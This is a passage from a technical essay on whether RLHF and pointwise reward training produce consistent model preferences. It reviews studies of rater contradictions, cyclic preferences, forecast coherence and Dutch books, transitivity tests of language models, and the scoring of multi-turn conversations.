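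A reward model could learn such scores from people who contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets of human ratings for contradictions. In one, a person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers identified three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

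Contradictions of this kind do not always reach the reward model, because random ones cancel when many people rate the same item. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the average ratings of the two versions were 48.2 and 49.3. In a pair about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% did so, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Only in the reactor pair did the wording shift the average substantially, which is what a reward model would learn. (One version mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, so some raters may have seen a real difference.)

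Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the majority harm label changes for 18.6% of requests when they remove the most inconsistent raters. This figure does not measure how often people contradict themselves. "Inconsistent" here describes raters whose scores vary widely across different requests on the same theme, and some of that variation may be justified. An appendix reports that, using samples of five raters, the majority label changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did.

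The more consistent raters judged requests 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the less consistent raters would raise the average harm rating as well as reduce noise in the labels. The researchers did not test whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

A reward model can also add errors of its own. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested reward models on pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. Given a question, the reward models scored the right answer above the other one 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance, while people chose correctly 82.8% of the time. Given an answer, the models scored it higher with the right question 49.4% of the time. This chance-level result is less surprising, because the Bradley–Terry loss never compares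 scores for different prompts.

The researchers then trained two policies, one with a standard reward model and one with a reward model given extra training on such pairs. People compared the policies' answers to 500 questions and preferred the policy with the improved reward model in 42.2% of cases and the other in 31.1%. They were unsure about the rest. Flaws in a reward model thus carry over to the policy. But Shen and colleagues tested whether reward models can tell different questions apart. Framing dependence is the opposite failure, in which the scores differ although the questions are the same.

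*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests for that failure in robotics, where developers use models to score recordings of a robot from 1 to 5 for progress towards a written goal. The researchers kept the recording fixed and reworded the goal. In one case, a model gave a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

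The benchmark has 2,390 recordings with about nine wordings each. A recording counts as contradictory if a model gives it a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another. When the new wordings described the desired end state instead of the action, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory scores on 61% of recordings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16%. RoboReward-4B, a smaller model trained specifically to score robots, did so on 9%. A single rewording changes the verdict less often, 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 5% for the other two, because the higher rates count any contradiction among the nine or so wordings.

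Jeung and colleagues also had the models pick the best of several recordings. Models that contradicted themselves less picked recordings with more real progress, even when their average errors were similar. The results show that training a reward model on its specific task can make it much steadier. However, the researchers did not train a robot on the scores, and reward models for text may be more or less sensitive to wording.

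### Cycles among replies to one prompt

Human preferences can also be cyclic when people compare replies to a single prompt. If the four rankings in Goldstein's table belonged to four groups of raters, a majority would prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A. This problem is different from that of a model making cyclic choices across three prompts.

Bradley–Terry scores, which always rank the replies to a prompt, cannot represent a cycle among them. If each reply beats the next 70% of the time, the best the formula can do is to give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe an alternative called a general preference model. It assigns each reply a list of numbers, or vector, $v(y)$, and computes a score for each pair of replies:

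$$s(y, y') = v(y)^\top W\, v(y'), \qquad W^\top = -W$$

The probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score. The condition on the matrix $W$ ensures that swapping the replies reverses the sign of $s$. In the simplest case, each vector is a point on a circle and $s$ is the sine of the angle from $y$ to $y'$. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, the scores for A over B, B over C, and C over A are all 0.87, so each of these preferences has a probability of 70%.

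On this circle, however, no fourth reply can beat all three. It beats only replies less than half a turn ahead of it, and A, B and C do not fit into half a circle. More dimensions make room for such a reply in some cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions there are cycles that leave no room for it. Their solution is to add an ordinary reward difference to the score:

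$$s(y, y') = r(y) - r(y') + v(y)^\top W\, v(y')$$

A fourth reply with a high enough $r$ can then beat A, B and C, while the vectors still represent the cycle among them.

Every reply in a cycle loses to another, so a cycle also changes what it means for a policy to be best. Methods for this case search for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three replies on the circle, that policy chooses each a third of the time.

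A general preference model doesn't help when a policy's choices across three prompts form a cycle, because it also compares only replies to the same prompt.

### Correct answers that fit together

Scoring answers separately can remove an inconsistency if the correct answers agree with one another. For example, a model that outputs $7 \times 8 = 54$ and $56 \div 8 = 7$ is inconsistent. A grader who scores only the multiplication still removes the inconsistency by correcting the wrong answer.

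Forecasts are a less obvious case, because a probability such as 70% is neither right nor wrong on a single day. The Brier score makes it possible to train on them anyway. If a model gives an event the probability $p$, its score is $-(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(p-o)^2\right] = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

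The best forecast is therefore $p = q$. If the chance of rain is 60%, the best answer to "Will it rain?" is 60% and the best answer to "Will it stay dry?" is 40%. The two forecasts sum to 100% even though each is scored separately.

A forecaster who doesn't know the true probability also loses points by being incoherent. Suppose a model gives rain 70% and dry weather 50%. Lowering both forecasts by ten percentage points makes them sum to 100%. This improves the total score from −0.34 to −0.32 if it rains, and from −0.74 to −0.72 if it stays dry. The objective still scores each forecast separately, but it rewards consistency here because exactly one of the two events must happen.

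The same model would lose money to a bookmaker. It would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone can construct bets that guarantee a bettor a loss if and only if the bettor's stated probabilities break the laws of probability (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). Such a set of bets, called a Dutch book, exploits inconsistent beliefs in the way a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences.

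In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on outcomes alone, with no term for consistency between answers. The training data combined about 52,000 questions they generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, with 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

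For each news question, the model gave one answer and a probability $p$ that the answer was right. A correct answer earned one point plus $1-(1-p)^2$, and a wrong one earned $-p^2$. If an answer has a chance $c$ of being right, its expected reward is $c + 2cp - p^2$. This is highest at $p = c$, so the model did best by reporting its real chance of being right.

The researchers then tested the model with the ten checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024). The checks use questions about events up to 2028 whose probabilities are logically related. The arbitrage score measures how much one could improve the forecasts no matter how the events turn out, as in the rain example, so lower is better.

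| Check | What coherence requires | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Consequence | An event is no more probable than something it implies | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| And | The probability of two events together fits their separate probabilities | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Negation | An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
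| All ten checks | | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Violations fell by 15% overall. The paper's main text gives the improvement as 44%, but its table does not support that figure. A second measure fell by only 4%, and the researchers report no margins of error, so the overall gain may be small. The increase in negation violations is surprising, because outcomes should favour coherence there as much as anywhere. One possible reason is that few training questions were yes-or-no questions.

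Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one consistency check at a time. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on the other checks.

Training on outcomes cannot settle a choice between tea and coffee, because no later outcome makes either answer correct. For such choices, any consistent ranking has to come from the raters.

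### What an update on one prompt does to another

The table model cannot explain the gains that Chandak and colleagues found, because the test questions were not in the training data and their rows would never have moved. In a real model, the shared weights carry an update from one prompt to others. Suppose a training step raises the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, with step size $\eta$ and advantage $A$. For a small step, the effect on reply $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ is approximately

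$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta A\; \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the same weight changes make both replies more probable, the sum is positive and the update raises both probabilities. If the replies depend on different weights, the sum is zero and the update doesn't change the probability of $y'$. If they need opposite changes, the sum is negative and the update makes $y'$ less probable.

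Sharing weights between comparisons can enforce consistency. Suppose a model has only three weights, the values of A, B and C, and chooses between any two options by the Bradley–Terry formula. A gradient step that raises the log-odds of A over B by 0.2 adds 0.1 to A's value and subtracts 0.1 from B's, which lowers the log-odds of B over C and of C over A by 0.1 each. The three log-odds always sum to zero, so no sequence of updates can produce a cycle.

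Shared weights can also spread an inconsistency. Imagine a different model that decides whether to recommend beef or yogurt over some fixed alternative. It has a value for each product and one weight for labels, which it adds if the label sounds favourable and subtracts if it sounds unfavourable. All the weights start at zero. One update then rewards recommending beef with the label "80% lean", adding 0.1 to the value of beef and 0.1 to the label weight:

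| Product and label | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Beef, "80% lean" | +0.2 |
| Beef, "20% fat" | 0 |
| Yogurt, favourable label | +0.1 |
| Yogurt, unfavourable label | −0.1 |

The model now responds to the labels of both products, although the update involved only beef. If training also rewards recommending beef labelled "20% fat" by the same amount, the changes to the label weight cancel and only the value of beef goes up. So the effect of an update depends on what the shared weights represent and which other prompts are in the data.

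It is hard to predict which answers an update will change, because a language model has billions of weights whose meanings are mostly unknown. Common training algorithms also rescale the update for each weight, so the formula is only a rough guide. The penalty does not directly prevent such changes outside the training data, because it is averaged over training prompts and no other term in the objective pulls answers to other prompts back towards the reference model. In the same training run, the forecasting model became more consistent across paraphrases and less consistent across negations, and neither change affected its reward.

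## How consistent are the choices of trained models?

Shared weights can make a model's answers to different prompts agree or conflict, and the pointwise objective does not determine which. Researchers have therefore given models thousands of separate choices and checked whether the answers are consistent.

### Testing noisy choices for transitivity

Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so researchers estimate the probability of each choice and test whether the probabilities are consistent with transitive preferences.

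Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, use two such patterns. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the more probable choices to form a ranking:

$$P_{AB} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \;\text{ and }\; P_{BC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; P_{AC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $P_{AB}$ is the probability that the model chooses A over B. The model may sometimes choose against its ranking, as long as it follows the ranking at least half the time on every pair.

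The mixture model of transitive preference explains the variation differently. It supposes that the chooser has several complete rankings, draws one at random for each question and answers according to it. Every ranking that places A above B and B above C also places A above C. The probability of drawing such a ranking is at least $P_{AB} + P_{BC} - 1$, so $P_{AC}$ must be at least that large:

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$$

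For up to five options, choice probabilities fit some mixture of rankings exactly when every triple meets this condition.

A mixture of transitive rankings can look cyclic in the aggregate. In Goldstein's example, four rankings produced a cycle with a probability of 0.6 at each step. This violates weak stochastic transitivity but satisfies the mixture condition, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.8, which is below the limit of 1.

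A mixture of rankings can produce only fairly weak cycles. If each step of a cycle has probability $p$, the condition becomes $3p - 1 \le 1$, so $p$ can be at most two thirds. The reference model in the earlier three-prompt example chose each step with probability 0.70, which is slightly too high for any mixture of rankings to produce.

A model can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the mixture condition, for example by choosing A over B and B over C 99% of the time but A over C only 60% of the time. A model that chooses between the two options with equal probability on every question satisfies both conditions, so passing these tests does not show that a model has preferences.

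### Base models and their chat versions

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3: five base models, trained only to predict text, and the chat or "instruct" version of each. The models chose between gambles taken from experiments on human transitivity, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. There were five sets of five gambles, and the researchers presented each pair within a set in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices across the ten models. Each choice was a separate prompt, so no answer could influence another.

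For each model, gamble set and format, the study compared weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model with an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities. It counted a violation when the data were at least about three times as probable under the unrestricted model. There were 11 violations in 600 comparisons, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, although the other formats conveyed the same information.

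The experiment cannot show whether RLHF caused this pattern, because the chat versions had also gone through supervised tuning on written examples and received the questions in a chat format that the base models did not. The base models may also have passed because they chose by position. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble 50% of the time and easily satisfy the mixture condition. In line with this, the mixture model consistently fitted the base models best.

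The experiment also used older models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. It limited both to a single token of output, so they could not write out any reasoning before answering.

### Orderly about content, sensitive to presentation

A model can rank options sensibly and still be influenced by the order in which they appear. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the quality of the ranking and the effect of order separately in twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The model answered with one letter, without reasoning first. When testing how the portfolios' content affected choices, the researchers averaged over both orders to cancel any bias towards a letter or position.

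With this correction, every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Eleven models ranked about 96% or more of the tested chains of three portfolios transitively. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 86%.

The results were very different when options A and B were the same portfolio. An unbiased model would give each letter half the probability, but nine of the twelve models put more than 95% on one letter on average. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but when they are only nearly equally good, an option's position can decide the choice.

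Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others should not affect the odds between the original two. The average score corresponds to a change in those odds by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. Such changes usually make a preference stronger or weaker without reversing it.

Buchanan and Foster also showed that training can reduce some of this sensitivity. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give the odds implied by a formula that values a portfolio at its expected return minus a penalty for risk. On new pairs, the model's estimated risk aversion was 0.00456, against a target of 0.0045. Its neutrality between letters rose from 0.84 to 0.99, where 1 means no bias. Transitivity fell from 99% to 96% with this target but reached 100% with a second target that was almost risk-neutral.

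The preference part of this training scored each pair of portfolios separately, but the choices became more uniform because all the targets came from the same formula. Other parts of the training objective may also have contributed to the neutrality.

The order of the options has a larger effect when they are hard to compare. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two short descriptions was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the two answers directly, so sampling noise did not affect the choices.

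In 36 of the 60 sets, including 10 of GPT-5.2's 12, the more probable choices formed a complete ranking of the principles. Random choices would form a ranking of seven items only 0.24% of the time. But swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second-least bad.

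A position bias alone can produce a transitive ranking. Suppose the pairs always list the principles in the same order, with loyalty before fairness and fairness before liberty. A model that always picks the first description will rank the principles in that order and pass the transitivity test. If the experimenter swaps the descriptions in every pair, the model will produce the reverse ranking and pass again.

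Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. Four of the five models now had a ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. The researchers call this order an artefact of aggregation.

That verdict is too strong about the two orders, because averaging over them is also the standard way to remove position bias. The average may reflect a real but weak tendency, or it may reflect severity, since people had rated the physical-care violations as more serious than the loyalty violations at every level. Either way, it is a poor guide to how a model will answer a single question asked once.

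### One ranking or several

A model's answers could vary and still come from a few coherent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examined this in seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life, and they chose which people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and four wordings, with randomly assigned labels.

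The simplest explanation for varied answers is one score per item plus independent random noise, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Models of this kind imply strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the more one-sided of those two results:

$$P_{AC} \ge \max(P_{AB}, P_{BC})$$

For nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than this explanation can account for. They remained significant when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording in the same order.

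Choices can violate this strict condition without forming a cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time, the choices still follow the ranking A, B, C. But some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

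Chawla and colleagues next fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings. On the moral dilemmas, the fit used almost all five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one for Gemma 4 31B. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ranking did.

They interpret the rankings on moral questions as distinct value systems within one model. On factual questions, the rankings look more like recurring mistakes. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States by population, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings placed it third, and the model's dominant ranking placed it 41st.

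Only 13 of the 60 sets in the moral-description experiment satisfied the mixture condition. This seems to contradict this account, but the two studies used different standards. Chawla and colleagues asked which model predicts better, whereas Wasson and colleagues required exact probabilities to meet every condition. A model that chooses A over B and B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 97% of the time, follows its ranking almost perfectly but still fails the mixture condition, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, which exceeds the limit of 1.

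Pooling answers from different wordings and orders also favours a mixture, because it blends several response patterns into one set of probabilities. When Wasson and colleagues averaged their sets, four of the five models satisfied the mixture condition as well.

So a mixture can be a useful summary without showing that a model has several value systems. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate multiple rankings from noise that is correlated between comparisons. A mixture also doesn't explain every inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking on the moral dilemmas, yet its answers there still violated strong stochastic transitivity.

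### Does coherence grow with scale?

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become larger and more capable. They gave models forced choices between statements about the state of the world. The choices were stable and transitive, and they fit a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that fitting numbers to a fixed list of choices proves little. They think a coherent chooser's preferences should extend to new cases. If a model would rather see a town get a decent library than a new car park, it should also prefer an excellent library to the car park.

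To test this, the researchers took statements from the earlier study and had a model write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these "ladders" after a second model checked that the order was clear. Each tested model then chose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, with each statement shown first in half of the trials. This gave 3,000 curves per model, one for each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement, showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement as it improved. A curve passed if this rate never fell from one version to the next.

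| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 in both modes, and the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 60.0%. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one between 91% and 99% of the time.

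This test is an unreliable way to rank models, because a curve fails if it dips slightly at one of its seven points but passes if it is completely flat. On average, Opus 4.6's choices barely changed as the statements improved, so its top score may partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements. The evidence on the effect of size within a model family is also limited, since it comes mainly from the three GPT-5.4 models. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes that effect hard to isolate.

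The portfolio experiment also lets us compare models of different sizes from the same family. In the last two columns, a score of 1 means that the letter or the added portfolio had no effect.

| Model | Transitive chains | Neutrality between letters | Stability when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 95.7% | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 98.3% | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 0.836 | 0.920 |
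| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 0.269 | 0.763 |

The larger models were slightly more transitive but more sensitive to presentation, possibly because they are more decisive. Buchanan and Foster estimate that the same difference in value shifts the log-odds about twice as much in the larger Qwen model as in the smaller one, and about four times as much in the larger Llama model. This leaves fewer near-ties that could make the choices intransitive. If a model's bias towards a letter grows in the same way, it will also shift the probabilities more.

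Mazeika and colleagues could therefore be right that transitivity improves with scale, and Ajayi and colleagues could also be right that greater transitivity does not guarantee broader coherence.

The ladder study also compares a model before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The base version of GLM-4.5 passed on 10.1% of curves, against 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. Most of this gap could come from the scoring, because the researchers read exact probabilities from the base model but counted choices over 20 trials for the finished one. Counts often tie, for instance at 20 out of 20, and a tie passes. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip fails the curve.

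A more robust measure is how closely a curve with no reversals fits the data, where 1 is a perfect fit. The base model scored 0.964 and the finished model 0.957, so there is no sign that post-training made the preferences more coherent.

Like the Llama comparison, this one measures the effect of all of post-training, not just RLHF. Isolating RLHF's effect would require comparing checkpoints of one model from immediately before and after RLHF, using the same prompts and scoring.

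### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

Probabilities are easier to check than preferences because they must obey fixed rules. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to forecast a stock's next-day return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked for the probability of each event in a separate session. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, they computed the largest profit that someone betting against the forecasts could guarantee.

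In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167. Suppose a ticket on a range pays $1 if the outcome falls in it. At the model's probabilities, a bettor could buy tickets on the two separate ranges for about 78 cents in total and sell one on the combined range for about 82 cents. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 3.3 cents whatever the outcome, or 1.1 cents per dollar across the three one-dollar stakes.

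The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. These figures also measure how far the forecasts were from being coherent. On average, changing each of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by at most 0.2 percentage points would make them coherent, while Mistral Small 3.2's would need changes of up to 20 points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

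Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. The model's answers were identical in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random sampling was not the main cause of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks increased its incoherence, including a mention that the person asking had had coffee that morning. The largest increases, about tenfold, came with expressions of optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

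When one prompt asked for all 14 probabilities, the incoherence almost disappeared, and the remainder was about the size of rounding errors. The model's forecasts are evidently more coherent when it sees the related questions together than when it answers them separately, as one would expect if training never compared its separate answers. The result does not establish that cause, however, because any forecaster can make numbers add up more easily when it sees them all. It also comes from one model and one kind of forecast.

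### What reasoning improves

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several model families on the four axioms of expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it finds some gamble between A and C as good as B. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.

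Across families and sizes, models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning can have this effect if the model calculates the same quantity on every prompt, which makes its answers consistent even though it answers each prompt separately. With reasoning on, for example, Qwen3-4B switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure payment.

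Reasoning helps less when there is no agreed quantity to calculate. In the ladder experiment, it raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 58% to 86% on global politics but only from 29% to 36% on personal freedom, though these categories contain just seven and three ladders. GLM-4.5 became less coherent overall with reasoning. Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning can increase a model's sensitivity to emotional cues. When the prompt told models to feel mild fear, they refused every gamble, although they may partly have been following the instruction.

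Cycles are already rare among simple, clearly described options, and reasoning usually reduces violations when the options share a common measure. Models still make conflicting forecasts in separate sessions and conflicting choices about contested values. Recent models were also strongly sensitive to the order and labels of options, but the experiments that measured this most directly had reasoning turned off, so it is unclear how much of the sensitivity remains when reasoning is on.

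## What goes unpenalized within a conversation when only the latest reply is scored?

GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became almost coherent when the model was asked for all of them in a single prompt. A conversation falls between that case and separate prompts. The model answers one question at a time, but its earlier answers stay in the prompt, so a grader can notice a contradiction and mark it down. Whether training discourages the contradiction depends on which replies are scored and what each score is based on.

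### How a dialogue becomes single-turn data

Let $x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_H, y_H$ be a conversation, where each $x$ is a message from the user and each $y$ is a reply by the model. To train on it with single-turn methods, developers usually treat everything before the last reply as one long prompt:

$$\underbrace{x_1,\, y_1,\, x_2,\, y_2,\, \ldots,\, x_H}_{\text{prompt}} \;\longrightarrow\; \underbrace{y_H}_{\text{reply to score}}$$

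Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, note that Rafailov and colleagues used this conversion when they applied DPO to dialogues. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a variant that splits a conversation with $n$ replies into $n$ examples, each containing one reply and the history before it. The model is then trained on every reply, but each score still covers only one reply.

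*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, explains that its paired conversations differ only in the last reply because, if they differed at several turns, it would be unclear which turn made one better. Only 10,000 of the model's 259,922 preference prompts, about 4%, are multi-turn.

In some of these conversations, the earlier user messages paraphrase the final question, which makes them well suited to catching answers that change with the wording. However, the preferred final reply comes from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, so the label doesn't depend on whether the reply agrees with the earlier answers.

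Scoring only the latest reply leaves earlier replies unpenalized, even if the reward model reads the whole conversation. Both candidates for the latest reply share the same history. If a contradiction within that history lowers both scores by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, just as it wouldn't if the reward model added a constant to the scores of all replies to a prompt.

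### Which reply takes the blame

Suppose a user asks an assistant to choose between two insurance plans that suit the user about equally well. The assistant recommends plan A without giving a reason. The user asks again with the plans described differently, and the assistant recommends plan B. The user asks a third time, and the assistant goes back to A.

At the third turn, either recommendation contradicts something the assistant has already said. Training on the last reply alone can teach the model to handle this contradiction gracefully, for example by admitting that it changed its mind, but it does not change the probabilities of the two earlier replies that caused it.

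To compare scoring rules, suppose the policy recommends A at the first turn, half the time without a reason and half the time because of its lower monthly price. The grader gives the reply without a reason 0.8 points because it is shorter, and gives the other 0.6. At each later turn, a reply earns one point if it keeps the previous recommendation and none if it reverses it. The chance of a reversal at each of these turns is 50% if the first reply gave no reason and 10% if it gave one.

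The table shows how far each reply in the A–B–A conversation scores above or below the average at that point, which determines whether training makes the reply more or less probable.

| What training scores | Turn 1: A, no reason | Turn 2: B | Turn 3: A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last reply | No update | No update | −0.5 |
| Each reply by itself | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each reply plus all later ones | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

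Scoring each reply by itself penalizes both reversals. But it also makes the first reply more probable, even though that reply made the reversals likely, because its score of 0.8 is above that turn's average of 0.7. When the score also counts later replies, the first reply's total in this conversation is 0.8, below the average of 2.1.

The total from a single conversation is a noisy measure of how good its first reply was, since a conversation that started the same way and happened to stay consistent would total 2.8. Conversations average 1.8 when they start without a reason and 2.4 when they start with one. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the later replies held fixed, the optimal probability of giving no reason is 60% if each reply is scored by itself and 23% if later replies also count.

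Scoring replies separately could still solve the problem. If training at the second and third turns eliminated the reversals, the first reply would no longer do harm. Leaving the first reply unpenalized matters most when a later reply cannot repair the damage, for instance because the user has already signed up for plan A.

Human preference data may have the same gap. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) observe that annotators usually rank replies after reading only the conversation so far. A user who asks about "football" could mean either of two sports, but a confident answer about one of them looks more complete than a clarifying question. The researchers suspect that this is why models rarely ask one.

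They instead labelled each candidate reply by what happened next. For each ambiguous question, they simulated several users who expected different answers. Each user replied to the clarifying question, and the model then answered. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected, and a direct answer won any tie. Across three small models, these labels improved F1, which measures how well the model's answers matched the expected ones, by 4–5% compared with standard labels. The training still adjusted the model's first reply, but the label now depended on the next exchange.

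### Histories that another model wrote

When people use a chatbot, its own earlier replies become part of the prompt. In converted dialogues, another model or an older version has usually written those replies. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes a dataset for training reward models, gives an extreme example. A separate model wrote the earlier assistant replies and could see the user's later messages. To keep each conversation coherent, the developers picked each reply from 16 candidates, partly by how well it fitted the user's next message. A policy that cannot read ahead will probably produce less coherent conversations than the ones used as prompts.

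Suppose the dataset's model reverses a recommendation 1% of the time at each of turns two, three and four, while the trained policy does so 10% of the time. About 3% of the training prompts for turn five will then contain a reversal, compared with about 27% of the policy's own conversations by that turn. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

Training on other models' histories can still help. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's reply at the end of a conversation with its own reply to the same request alone. The final request contained everything needed to answer it, so if a model handled both settings equally well, its in-conversation reply would win about 50% of the time. That reply won 47.6% of comparisons for GPT-5.2 and 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat. It won 35.0% for a version of Olmo 3 trained on single-turn preferences,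 and adding 20,000 multi-turn conversations to the preference data raised this to 44.2%. But other models wrote the histories in both the training data and the test, so the result does not show how well the model handles its own earlier mistakes.

Gao and colleagues designed a method, REFUEL, that trains on the policy's own conversations and also counts what follows each reply. The policy talks to a simulated user, and the algorithm picks one turn at random. It draws two replies to the history at that turn and continues both conversations to the end. Let $Q^\pi(s,y)$ be the expected return from giving reply $y$ after history $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. The difference between the two final rewards is, on average, the difference in this value:

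$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(\text{conversation after } y) - r(\text{conversation after } y')\right] = Q^\pi(s,y) - Q^\pi(s,y')$$

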